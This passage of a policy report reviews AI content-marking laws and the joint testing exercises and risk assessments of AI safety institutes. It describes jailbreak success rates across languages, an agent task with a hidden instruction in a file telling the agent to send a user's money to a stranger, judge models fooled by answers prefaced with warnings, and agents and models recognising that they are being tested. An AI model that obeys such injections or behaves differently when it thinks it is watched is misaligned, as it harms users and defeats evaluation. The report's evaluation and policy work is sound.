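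People and organisations that use the systems have separate duties. They must visibly label deepfakes, meaning images, sound or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. They must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, adds that creators of satire and fiction may place the notice where it does not spoil the work.

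The Act does not specify which marks are good enough. Independent experts addressed this in a voluntary code published in June 2026, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026). They concluded that no single technique meets the Act's requirements that marking be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. Companies that sign the code therefore mark most content with both signed metadata and a watermark that remains if the metadata is lost. Plain text needs only the watermark, and very short text needs no mark. Signatories may also keep fingerprints or logs of their systems' output, but cannot rely on these alone.

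Signatories must also offer a free tool that lets people check whether content came from their system. They must test their marks against ordinary handling, such as compression, cropping, screenshots, repeated translation, and printing and scanning, and against deliberate attempts to remove or copy a mark. Detectors that work without marks are optional, because the experts did not consider them "mature enough" to meet the Act's requirements.

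One weak point in the code is that watermarks, unlike metadata, have no established standards, so a person who finds a suspicious video may have to try one company's checker after another. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to fix this by adopting a common way of sending queries to one another's detectors, joining a shared detection service, or adding a public "signpost" to the content that tells people which detector to use.

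The other weakness is that there is no agreed way to measure whether a mark is robust. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories test their marks with their own benchmarks, so two companies could both report good results after applying very different levels of compression. The Network's members had identified this gap under their second question a year earlier. Signatories could immediately use a benchmark from the Network.

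By the end of July 2026, about 190 organisations had signed the code, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, the developer of Grok, is not on the European Commission's published list. Companies that have not signed must still obey the Act, and they have to persuade national authorities one by one that their own methods are adequate.

### Europe's ban on intimate images

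The EU amended the AI Act to forbid anyone to sell, supply or use an AI system that generates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It did so because marking AI-generated images would have done little to help the people whom Grok's users digitally undressed. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

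The ban also affects general-purpose image generators. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that providers need adequate safeguards against such output, for example abuse detection. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament and one of the ban's architects, told Entrevue that he wanted to go after the technology instead of reprimanding platforms.

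That will be hard. On the first day, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, according to figures from the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* (2026). Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission immediately asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep undressing apps out of their stores, search results and social networks.

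One day is too little time to judge a law, and some of those sites may still close or block European users. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted by Entrevue, expects the ban to make this material harder to create and to push large companies into better safeguards. That seems right for companies with offices and revenue in Europe, but an anonymous site hosted elsewhere has much less to lose.

### China, India and the limits of compatibility

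China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated and Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025. Companies must put a visible or audible notice on most generated content, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that gives the provider's name or code and a reference number for the item. Watermarks are optional. India amended its information technology rules in February 2026 to require services to label synthetic images, sound and video prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. Large social media platforms must also ask uploaders whether their material is synthetic, and check the answer.

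All three systems rely on metadata, and none forbids additional marks, so one file could in principle satisfy them all. But a file made for one market may well fail in another. For example, a company that follows the European code would give a synthetic photograph of an imaginary mountain village signed metadata and a watermark. The picture needs no visible label in Europe, because it resembles no real place and so is not a deepfake. Without one, it would break India's rules and usually China's. If its metadata stated only that AI had made it, which is enough under the European code, it would also lack the reference number that China requires.

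Conversely, a picture with a Chinese notice and unsigned metadata would lack both the signature and the watermark that the European code calls for. Its provider could still try to convince a European authority that the marking was sufficient, but the argument would be weak if taking a screenshot removed the metadata.

The order of the steps matters because if a platform stamps a visible notice on a picture after the generator has signed it, the signature no longer matches. A company that wants to meet all three sets of rules should add the notice first, then the watermark, then the metadata, and sign last. Governments could agree on details like this order without agreeing on much else.

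### What governments could still do together

A common marking standard is the most obvious next step. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for news media, already reads the European code as encouraging publishers to put richer information into C2PA records. Governments could start with a shared field that marks a file as synthetic, plus an agreed signpost for watermarks. Deciding what else the record should contain is harder, because a unique identifier that helps police trace a fraudster could also help a government trace a satirist. The Network's members acknowledged that a robust watermark might let others track people without their consent. Agreement on a minimal record therefore looks realistic, but a standard that identifies users would probably divide even the Network's members.

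Shared detector tests would need less political agreement. Each institute could contribute genuine and synthetic material in its own languages, as members contributed prompts when they tested safeguards in ten languages. They would keep part of the collection secret so that developers could not train on it, and publish both error rates for each language and type of content. Little of this is sensitive, although the institutes would need to handle successful attacks on watermarks carefully because forgers could copy them. Each new generation of image and video models would make the results out of date, so the members would need to repeat the tests regularly.

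Joint enforcement against services abroad could help more victims, but it is much further from what the institutes do now. In 2024 a Korean official complained that even known violations on Telegram were difficult to deal with because it had no servers in his country, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Promote Legislation on Generative AI Watermark*. Every government has this problem with some service. Police forces could share evidence and ask the host country to act. Regulators could press app stores, search engines, advertisers and payment companies in several markets at once, so that a site loses its customers even if it stays online. Bruna Martins dos Santos of Witness, a human rights organisation, has called for oversight of this whole chain.

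AI safety institutes may therefore be the wrong bodies to handle synthetic content. Fraud and child abuse were crimes before generative AI, and police have the powers to investigate them. Platforms decide what spreads and can remove a fake without proof of how it was made. Institutes have no power to close websites, and work on watermarks takes their experts' time away from dangers that few other public bodies can study. The case for letting police and platforms lead is strong for fraud and the undressing sites, because a criminal who clones a voice will not label the call, and the operators of those sites have no safeguards for an institute to test.

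The case is weaker for widely used generators. A regulator in Europe now has to decide whether a company's safeguards against sexual images are adequate, and someone has to test whether they withstand fine-tuning or a cleverly worded request. Police forces rarely have the staff for that, and platforms that build their own image generators would be testing their own products. University researchers face a legal obstacle, because testing whether a model will produce child abuse material may create material that is illegal to possess. A state institute can get authorisation for such tests more easily than most, and can share the results with its partners without passing on the images.

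## Testing foundation models together: the joint exercises of 2024 and 2025

Members of the Network have published three joint testing exercises, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. In each, several institutes ran agreed tests on the same models and compared their results. They mainly wanted to learn how to test, so the reasons scores differed matter more than the scores. Separately, the British and American institutes have tested companies' models before release.

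| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models as agents, two more for cyber tasks |
| Subjects | School mathematics, reading, general knowledge | Safeguards, hacking skill | Data leakage, fraud, hacking skill |
| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Size | Three public benchmarks | 699 prompts in the full English set, plus two cyber benchmarks | 156 tasks per language, plus 119 cyber tasks |
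| Who ran the models | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, with repeats by Japan and Australia; United Kingdom for cyber | Singapore, with variations by France and Korea; United Kingdom, EU and Australia for cyber |

### November 2024: three institutes, one model, different scores

For the pilot, the three institutes chose Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta had released for anyone to download. Their staff met weekly through October and November and recorded every choice of settings and prompts. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports each institute's results on two of the three benchmarks, so readers can see where the differences came from.

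The clearest case is GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems for schoolchildren. All three institutes first showed the model eight solved examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Yet Singapore's first score was 89.9 per cent, while the final British and American scores were 94.8 and 96.4 per cent.

To find the cause, the teams exchanged their code and read through the model's answers together. They traced it to differences in their test setups, not to the model's ability. The institutes' programs extracted the final number from the model's written reasoning in different ways. The institutes had also set different limits on answer length, and a model that reasons correctly but reaches the limit before stating its result gets no credit. After the teams fixed the code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

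The British and American teams had given margins of error of 0.6 and 0.5 points. Those margins cover chance variation in the results but not mistakes in the marking program. Singapore's correction of 6.3 points was more than ten times as large as either margin, and equivalent to about 83 problems on the benchmark's standard test set of 1,319. A government that had seen only Singapore's first figure, with a small margin of error, would have had no reason to doubt it.

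The second benchmark, SQuAD 2.0, tests reading comprehension. The model gets a passage and a question, and it loses marks if it makes up an answer when the passage doesn't contain one. Nobody had made a mistake this time, but the scores were further apart than on the first benchmark.

| Institute | Solved examples | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | None | Basic | 73.3 |
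| Singapore | Four | Basic | 77.5 |
| United States | None | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the words in the model's answer that belong to the correct answer) and recall (the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave). F1 is twice their product divided by their sum. Suppose the correct answer is "Norman conquest" and the model writes "Norman conquest of England". Precision is 2/4, recall is 2/2, and F1 is about 0.67, although the answer is acceptable. Telling the model to reply with the shortest possible phrase would raise the score to 1 without making the model any better at reading. So the American team's extra work on its prompt may have drawn out more of the model's ability, or led it to answer in the format that scores well, or both. The institutes concluded that testers should report a range of results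 from different prompts, and that the right amount of effort depends on the purpose of the test.

Only the American institute ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, which tests general knowledge in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the solved examples in the prompt were all in English, so they helped the model less in some languages than in others. The members suggested writing examples in every language next time, which would require native speakers.

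### February 2025: ten languages and an unreliable judge

The second exercise is the language test cited earlier as an example of a suitable joint project. Its prompts included 251 jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards), 148 prompts on privacy, and 100 each on violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. For some languages, the institutes translated only part of the set. An answer was acceptable if it did not help or encourage the harm. When a person and the judging model disagreed, the person's verdict counted.

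Vij and colleagues report average acceptability rates of 85.1 per cent for one model and 73.7 per cent for the other. The models were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of them acceptably. In the Japanese institute's own run, jailbreaks worked on one model 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English. On privacy, however, English was behind the best other language by 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. The statement that safeguards are "slightly weaker outside English" is therefore true on average but a poor guide to any particular risk.

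*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found a gap in the same direction with a much smaller test. The researchers put 100 harmful requests to a small Llama model in English and five other languages, using machine translation and an automated judge. The model produced some harmful content in every language except English. The test took about two hours on one computer, but no native speakers checked the judge's verdicts.

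The joint exercise shows why that last omission matters. The judging model disagreed with people on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin, and on less than 5 per cent in four of the ten languages. Even these rates make the judge look better than it was. The Japanese team broke down 400 answers from each model to the prompts on crime, privacy and intellectual property:

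| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable answers, according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, caught by the judging model | 41 | 11 |
| Of these, missed by the judging model | 40 | 19 |
| Acceptable answers, according to people | 80% | 92.5% |
| Acceptable answers, according to the judging model | 90% | 97% |

On acceptability, the judge agreed with people on about 90 per cent of Model 1's answers but missed 59 of the 111 bad ones. The overall rate hides these misses because most of the answers were harmless, a problem shared by detectors of synthetic content. The Japanese team thought the judge showed promise for screening because it never rejected an answer that people accepted. That seems generous, since the purpose of a safety screen is to catch bad answers.

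The most common reason for the judge's mistakes was a warning at the start of an answer. If the model said that something was illegal and then explained how to do it, the judge often marked the answer as safe. In a French test, the model had to keep a password secret. It refused to reveal the password but gave it away by naming it as a word that was not the password. The judge decided that the model had kept the secret. The judge also accepted an English story about an armed townsman with a Western name but rejected the same story in Farsi, in which he had an Afghan name.

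Human verdicts were also an imperfect standard. Four Korean reviewers disagreed significantly in several cases, and one reviewer sometimes changed a verdict on a second reading. The Japanese team noted that the reviewers could see the automated verdict while they worked, which may have influenced them to agree with it. If so, the true rate of disagreement between reviewers and the automated verdicts could be higher than the published rate.

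The models also often did not answer in the language of the test. One of them replied in English to more than 75 per cent of the Telugu prompts. One model, possibly the same one, replied to Cantonese prompts entirely in English half the time and entirely in Mandarin another 42 per cent of the time. Many of the Telugu answers counted as harmless because they were unrelated to the question. A model can thus get a good safety score in a language because it barely understands that language, and the score may fall when the model improves.

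The exercise had a less publicised cyber strand. The UK institute ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking puzzles, in English and Korean with ten attempts each, for a total of 800 runs. It also ran 13,000 prompts from a French government benchmark ten times each, and Japan compared results in Japanese and English. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives these totals but no success rates. The members reported that agreeing on prompts and software beforehand reduced the time they spent working out why their results differed.

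### July 2025: agents with tools

The third exercise tested agents, which can take harmful actions as well as describe them, so it needed a different kind of test. The Network published the exercise on 17 July 2025, alongside a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Adan and colleagues record that the United States did not take part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the cyber strand.

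In Singapore's strand, each agent received a task and a set of simulated tools, such as an email program or a file reader. It could call the tools in any order, and the testers recorded each step along with its stated reasoning. Two judging models and a person then assessed the whole record. The tasks covered three situations:

- A user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent should refuse.
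- A user asks for something harmless, but a file that the agent opens contains a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent should ignore the instruction and finish the job.
- A harmless request contains a trap. For example, the agent has to post a list of messages, one of which includes a password. It should leave out the password or ask.

Most tasks came from public benchmarks, and the institutes had to rewrite some of them because they had been made for chatbots. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on phishing and impersonation. Tools made translation harder. If a translator changes a name in the task but not in the tool's data, the agent fails for a reason unrelated to safety. The institutes translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools, and could not check every function.

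According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, the larger model, called A, passed 46 per cent of tasks on average across the languages, and the smaller model B 23 per cent. The English results and three of the national reports give an idea of the spread:

| | English | French | Hindi | Farsi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 57% | 51% | 48% | 47% |
| Model B | 24% | 35% | 26% | 21% |

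Model A was safest in English, while Model B did better in French. With 156 tasks, chance alone can move a score by 7 or 8 points either way, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The institutes reached a similar conclusion and found no consistent pattern by language.

They also cautiously suggested that the low pass rates point to greater safety problems with agents than with chatbots. This may well be right, but the two exercises treated incompetence in opposite ways. Muddled answers often counted as acceptable in the language test, whereas an agent failed a harmless task if it could not work its tools. In English, about 30 per cent of harmless tasks ended in some such failure, so a pass rate of 46 per cent doesn't mean that the agent behaved dangerously in the other 54 per cent.

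The Canadian team that checked the Farsi results found that when agents agreed to a harmful request, they often completed it in English but only partly in Farsi, because they could not manage the tools. The team expects such agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

The judging models did worse than before. One disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Both were usually too lenient, although they were stricter than the human reviewers in Mandarin. A common disagreement was over agents that started a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. Human reviewers failed these agents because they had already gone along with the request, while a judging model might pass them because no harm had yet occurred. Clearer rules would settle this kind of disagreement, but they would do little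 to prevent errors like one in which the judging models mistook a transfer of money out of stolen accounts for a harmless task.

Some agents also noticed that the situation was artificial. One made up an identity, filled in an application for a US Social Security number, and advised the user to use such simulations responsibly. The testers counted at least seven such cases in English. These cases don't show whether the agents would have refused if they had believed the requests were real.

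### Why two institutes get different scores

The cyber strand of the third exercise dealt with this question. The British, European and Australian testers gave two open models, E and F, the 40 Cybench puzzles and 79 easier ones from a benchmark called Intercode. In each puzzle, the agent has to find a hidden string of text by breaking a code or exploiting a weakness. The testers then changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark mattered most. With standard instructions, Model E succeeded in 67.5 per cent of attempts on Intercode and 10.5 per cent on Cybench, while Model F succeeded in 56.5 and 8.2 per cent. If two institutes both say they have tested "hacking ability" but used different benchmarks, their results may not be comparable.

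Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, affected one of the two models much more than the other. A model produces text by drawing each word from a list of candidates with assigned probabilities. If two candidates have probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent at temperature 1, the more likely word's probability rises to 94 per cent at 0.5 and falls to 67 per cent at 2. When the testers raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried more than twice as many different actions on Intercode, and its average score fell by 39 per cent. Model F hardly changed, probably because its settings limited it to the 64 most likely candidates at each step. Model E had no such limit, so the same temperature did not produce the same randomness in both models. The closing summary of the institutes' report mistakenly attributes the decline to Model F.

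The way testers count attempts can change a score more than any of this. On 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles, Model F succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. An agent that solves a puzzle in three attempts out of ten scores 30 per cent if the tester reports the average, and 100 per cent if one success is enough. Both methods are legitimate. The average shows how far a company can rely on the agent, but a criminal can try again after a failure, so the second figure seems more relevant to misuse.

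Faults in the test environment lower scores without anyone noticing. In one Intercode puzzle, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of the error. In another, the agent could not download a file that any web browser could open, and neither model ever solved the puzzle. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40 per cent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 per cent of Model E's. A better agent might have worked around many of these faults, but an institute with fewer faults in its set-up would have reported higher scores for the same models.

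Other settings mattered less than the testers had expected. Doubling the text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), brought almost no extra successes. Removing one of the tools made little difference because the agents found another way to reach the same program. Extra instructions to reason step by step did not help and may have lowered scores slightly. In the pilot, the team that used detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning had scored highest, so that finding about prompts did not carry over to this benchmark.

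Translation adds differences that are hard to remove even with perfect software. The Malay version of a request to "forge" handwriting used a word meaning "copy", which made the request sound innocent. National law can also change what a prompt tests. One prompt, meant to test copyright infringement, asked for T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but his copyright in Canada expired at the start of 2016, so the request was legal under the Canadian rules that the Canadian reviewers applied.

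### Tests before release

In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested two models, which they could access before the public did. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and published results for OpenAI's o1 in December. The access came from voluntary agreements that the American institute had signed with Anthropic and OpenAI that August. In 2026, further agreements brought Google, Microsoft and xAI into government testing.

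Early access is most useful when testers get the right version of the model. They need the version the public will get to find out whether its safeguards work. To find out what the model could do if someone defeated those safeguards, they need a version that does not refuse requests, because a refusal to write an attack program does not show whether the model could write one. The developer chooses the version, so an agreement that promises only "access" may allow a thorough test or a very limited one.

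The other members of the Network did not take part in the two tests of 2024, though they could read the published findings, as anyone could. The Bletchley plan to share results applied only where sharing was safe, so governments could follow it and still share very little.

Singapore's error in the pilot came to light because three teams had run the same model and could read one another's code and transcripts. The other members cannot check for such errors if they receive only a final score for an unreleased model. They have to trust that the testers' program read the answers correctly, that the files were in place and that the prompts drew out what the model could do. Sharing the settings, the code and a sample of transcripts would help a good deal, at least for tests that reveal nothing about weapons. Where the transcripts are dangerous, the partners may have to settle for a description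 of the method.

### Were the joint exercises too easy?

Critics could object that the Network's exercises avoided the models and dangers that led governments to set up safety institutes. The members tested models that were already on the market or free to download. Their prompts dealt with plagiarism, tax evasion and phishing more than with biological weapons. In the pilot, the members acknowledged that two of the three benchmarks were probably too easy for current models to give informative scores. No company had to delay or change a product because of the exercises.

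The members reply that these were trials of method, and that they said so each time. The announcement of the second exercise warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that either model was safe or unsafe to release. Easy material also has advantages in a trial. When two institutes get scores of about 95 and 96 on school mathematics and a third gets 90, everyone suspects an error in the program. The same error could pass for a real finding on a new test of a dangerous ability, where there is no reliable figure to compare against. Open models let every institute run the same files without asking a company, and mild prompts let the participating governments, including Kenya and Korea, share everything.

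The exercises also improved in some ways. After the pilot, the members agreed in advance on prompts and software for the cyber tests. In the third exercise, they kept the automated verdicts off the reviewers' main sheet. They had recommended after the second exercise that tests be run several times, but they again based the main fraud and leakage results on a single run for each model and language, although the cyber strand used ten.

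The reply is convincing for the pilot but less so for the third exercise, because some lessons about method depend on how capable the model is. The testers found that extra tokens did not help Models E and F, but warned that a low token limit could hide a real ability in stronger models. A dangerous agent is one that can make use of a long run, so an institute that copied these settings to a frontier model could underestimate it. The same problem affects the Farsi results, where a lack of skill looked like safety.

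The defence also assumes that the members will use what they have learned. In November 2026, Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after the one in July 2025. Since then, the Network has published guidance, including its best-practice document of July 2026, and the UK institute has run its own cyber tests on far stronger systems. But the members could also test a current frontier model together without access before its release. Model A in the third exercise was already a closed commercial model, so they have shown that they can work with one. They could run their corrected fraud and leakage tasks several times on each leading model as soon as it goes on sale.

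## Risk assessment of advanced systems: from the 2024 joint statement to the thresholds of 2026

A government with a reliable test score must still decide whether a model is too dangerous to sell and on what terms people may use it. For that it needs a risk assessment, the third subject the Network's members chose in San Francisco. Assessors work from a hazard towards a decision, and a test usually informs only one of the steps in between.

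### From a hazard to a decision

With biological weapons, the hazard is that a model could provide enough knowledge of biology to help someone start an epidemic. Assessors then map a pathway to harm, which sets out who the attacker might be, what they would have to do, and where the model would help. They estimate how likely an attack is, how many people it would hurt, and how far the company's safeguards reduce the danger. Whoever decides whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back needs these estimates first.

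The arithmetic is simple, but the real numbers are hard to find. In an invented example, an attack has four stages, with success rates of 50, 30, 10 and 20 per cent. The chance of completing all four is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.003, so 100 attempts would lead to an average of 0.3 successful attacks. A model that doubles the chance of success at the hardest stage doubles that average to 0.6. If safeguards stop the model from helping in 90 of the 100 attempts, the average falls to 0.33.

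Assessors can learn something about the hardest stage from a test of biological skill. They need intelligence services to estimate the number of attempts, epidemiologists to estimate the likely deaths, and testers to try to break the safeguards. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that more people will try because a model can help them.

Assessors usually look at marginal risk, which is the increase over 0.3, because that much risk existed without the model. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, treats marginal risk as one of the features that make a risk suitable for a company's safety framework. The size of the increase depends on what assessors compare the model with, and companies do not all make the same comparison.

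### Six principles and no threshold

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) sets out six principles. They are general, so the right-hand column below applies each one to biological risk.

| An assessment should be | What this would demand in practice |
|---|---|
| Actionable | Decide in advance which finding leads to which measure, for example that a model stays off general sale if it lets novices make a known pathogen |
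| Transparent | Publish the method and the result, except for details that would help an attacker or expose private or commercial information |
| Comprehensive | Use several methods, follow the harm through to real use on a large scale, and consider benefits such as new medicines |
| Multistakeholder | Involve virologists, public health officials and the people most at risk, as well as computer scientists |
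| Iterative | Repeat the assessment at regular intervals before and after release, and take account of actual misuse |
| Reproducible | Record the methods and results well enough for another institute to repeat the work |

The members also wanted estimates to be falsifiable, which rules out claims as vague as "low risk". An estimate that fewer than one novice in ten would complete a certain procedure in eight weeks with the model's help would qualify, because a team with a laboratory could disprove it.

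Some of the principles conflict when the subject is weapons. A record that lets another institute repeat a dangerous test could also help an attacker. The members accepted this and asked for transparency and reproducibility only as far as possible.

The 2024 joint statement does not set a shared limit on acceptable risk. It states that an institute "can" define its risk tolerance in advance, and that each member would "retain flexibility" to conduct and adapt its own assessments. Two institutes could therefore follow all six principles and reach opposite decisions about the same model. The statement helps governments check the quality of an assessment, but gives them little help in deciding whether to worry about a partner's finding.

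### Promises, reports and a European code

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a company or government has to add safeguards or make a decision. Most of the thresholds now in use go back to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made in Seoul in May 2024. The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, two companies from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China.

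According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promised to state the threshold at which a severe risk would be intolerable and explain how they chose it, taking advice from their home governments "as appropriate". They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep a risk below its threshold. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies had joined by February 2025.

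Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would work together to determine where risks become severe. Companies have since set thresholds, but the capability thresholds they applied in 2026 were still their own. Some have also not provided the explanation they promised. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found that OpenAI had not explained how it defined its thresholds, and that Google DeepMind mentioned "ongoing analysis" without giving details.

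The G7 chose reporting instead. It drew up a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, during Japan's presidency, and asked the OECD to find ways to monitor it. Since February 2025, organisations have been able to describe their practices in a standard questionnaire, and the answers are public. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Organisations answer in narrative form, so they can adapt their replies to their own circumstances. UDLAP, a Mexican university, considers this one of the framework's greatest assets but also a limitation.

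In May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler version aimed partly at small businesses. OECD (2026) lists more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use it, including Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI were not on this first list, though they could still submit reports. Wider participation may well spread good habits, but a questionnaire suitable for a school will give governments little information about biological weapons risks.

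The European Union's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose models (2025) is closer to law. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, about two months after the deadline that CSIS had noted. Its safety chapter covers only the most powerful models. Companies that sign the chapter assess four dangers in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They also propose in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and explain their reasoning to the EU AI Office in a report on each model.

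The *International AI Safety Report* covers AI in general rather than particular models. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* (2026) summarises the 2026 edition as finding that capabilities and risks are growing, from cyber misuse to unreliable answers, and that companies manage these risks unevenly. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so assessors should give a low score less weight than a high one.

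### What 153 novices did in a laboratory

Models do well on written biology tests, but these tests show little about whether the models help people do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this question. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

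The tasks imitated the way scientists build a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a virus that does not cause disease. The core tasks were, in order, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Participants got goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

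With AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) without it. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is wide because few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they found, a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so the result of 5.2 against 6.6 per cent does not show that the models were harmless.

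Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, more people completed the step in the AI group. A statistical model that combined all the tasks estimated an effect of 1.32 times on the core sequence, with a 95 per cent range from 0.69 to 2.35. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

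If assessors used that estimate for the hardest stage in the invented example above, 100 attempts without safeguards would lead to about 0.40 attacks instead of 0.30, with a range of 0.21 to 0.71. Because that range includes 0.30, assessors still can't be sure these models raised the risk at all, even with data from the largest and longest trial of its kind.

The trial is an even poorer guide to later models. Participants struggled most with assembling DNA, partly because the models often invented wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Hong and colleagues point out that newer systems built for biology make far fewer such errors, so DNA assembly may now be less of an obstacle. OpenAI's own figures also suggest improvement. On its test of genomic data analysis, the success rate rose from 16.7 per cent with one version of its biology model to 37.7 per cent with the next, according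 to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026).

People may also get better at using AI. Two in five participants in the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, and both groups found YouTube more useful than any single model. But the organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some of the work. A real attacker would have to find the equipment and materials and combine all the steps. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

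The other difficulty is that such trials are slow. Two new models came out during the eight weeks, and the paper appeared six months after the last session. Governments that insist on this quality of evidence will always be judging models that companies have already replaced. Half a dozen institutes could shorten the wait if each ran one site with the same protocol, which would also provide the larger sample this trial lacked. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design, and state funding would remove that connection.

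### Two companies, two scales

While such evidence is scarce, governments depend heavily on the companies' own reports. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for biological and chemical ability, High and Critical. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has two, CB-1 for non-novel weapons and CB-2 for novel ones.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | The model gives people with a basic relevant background meaningful help to create a known threat | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to create or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and deploy it |
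| Upper threshold | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new biological agent without human intervention | A well-resourced team can develop and deploy a new weapon with the model in place of a world-leading specialist |
| Comparison | Tools available in 2021 | The best AI models of 2023, stated for the upper threshold only |
| Company's plan at the upper threshold | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Extend its existing protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detection and response |

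The companies' lower thresholds look similar, and Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) calls their definitions "slight variations on the same core", but these variations could change how a model is classified. A model that helps a novice make a known pathogen, but not spread it, would reach OpenAI's lower threshold and might not reach Anthropic's. If a model could run a laboratory by itself and produce a regulated pathogen, OpenAI would have to classify the model as Critical, while Anthropic could still place it in the lower class because the pathogen isn't new.

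The baseline also matters. OpenAI measures how much help a model gives beyond the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, so everything that chatbots have added since then counts as an increase. Anthropic's upper threshold uses a baseline that includes the AI available in 2023. Both baselines are at least fixed. If the companies compared each model with its predecessor instead, many small increases could add up to a grave danger without any single model showing a large one.

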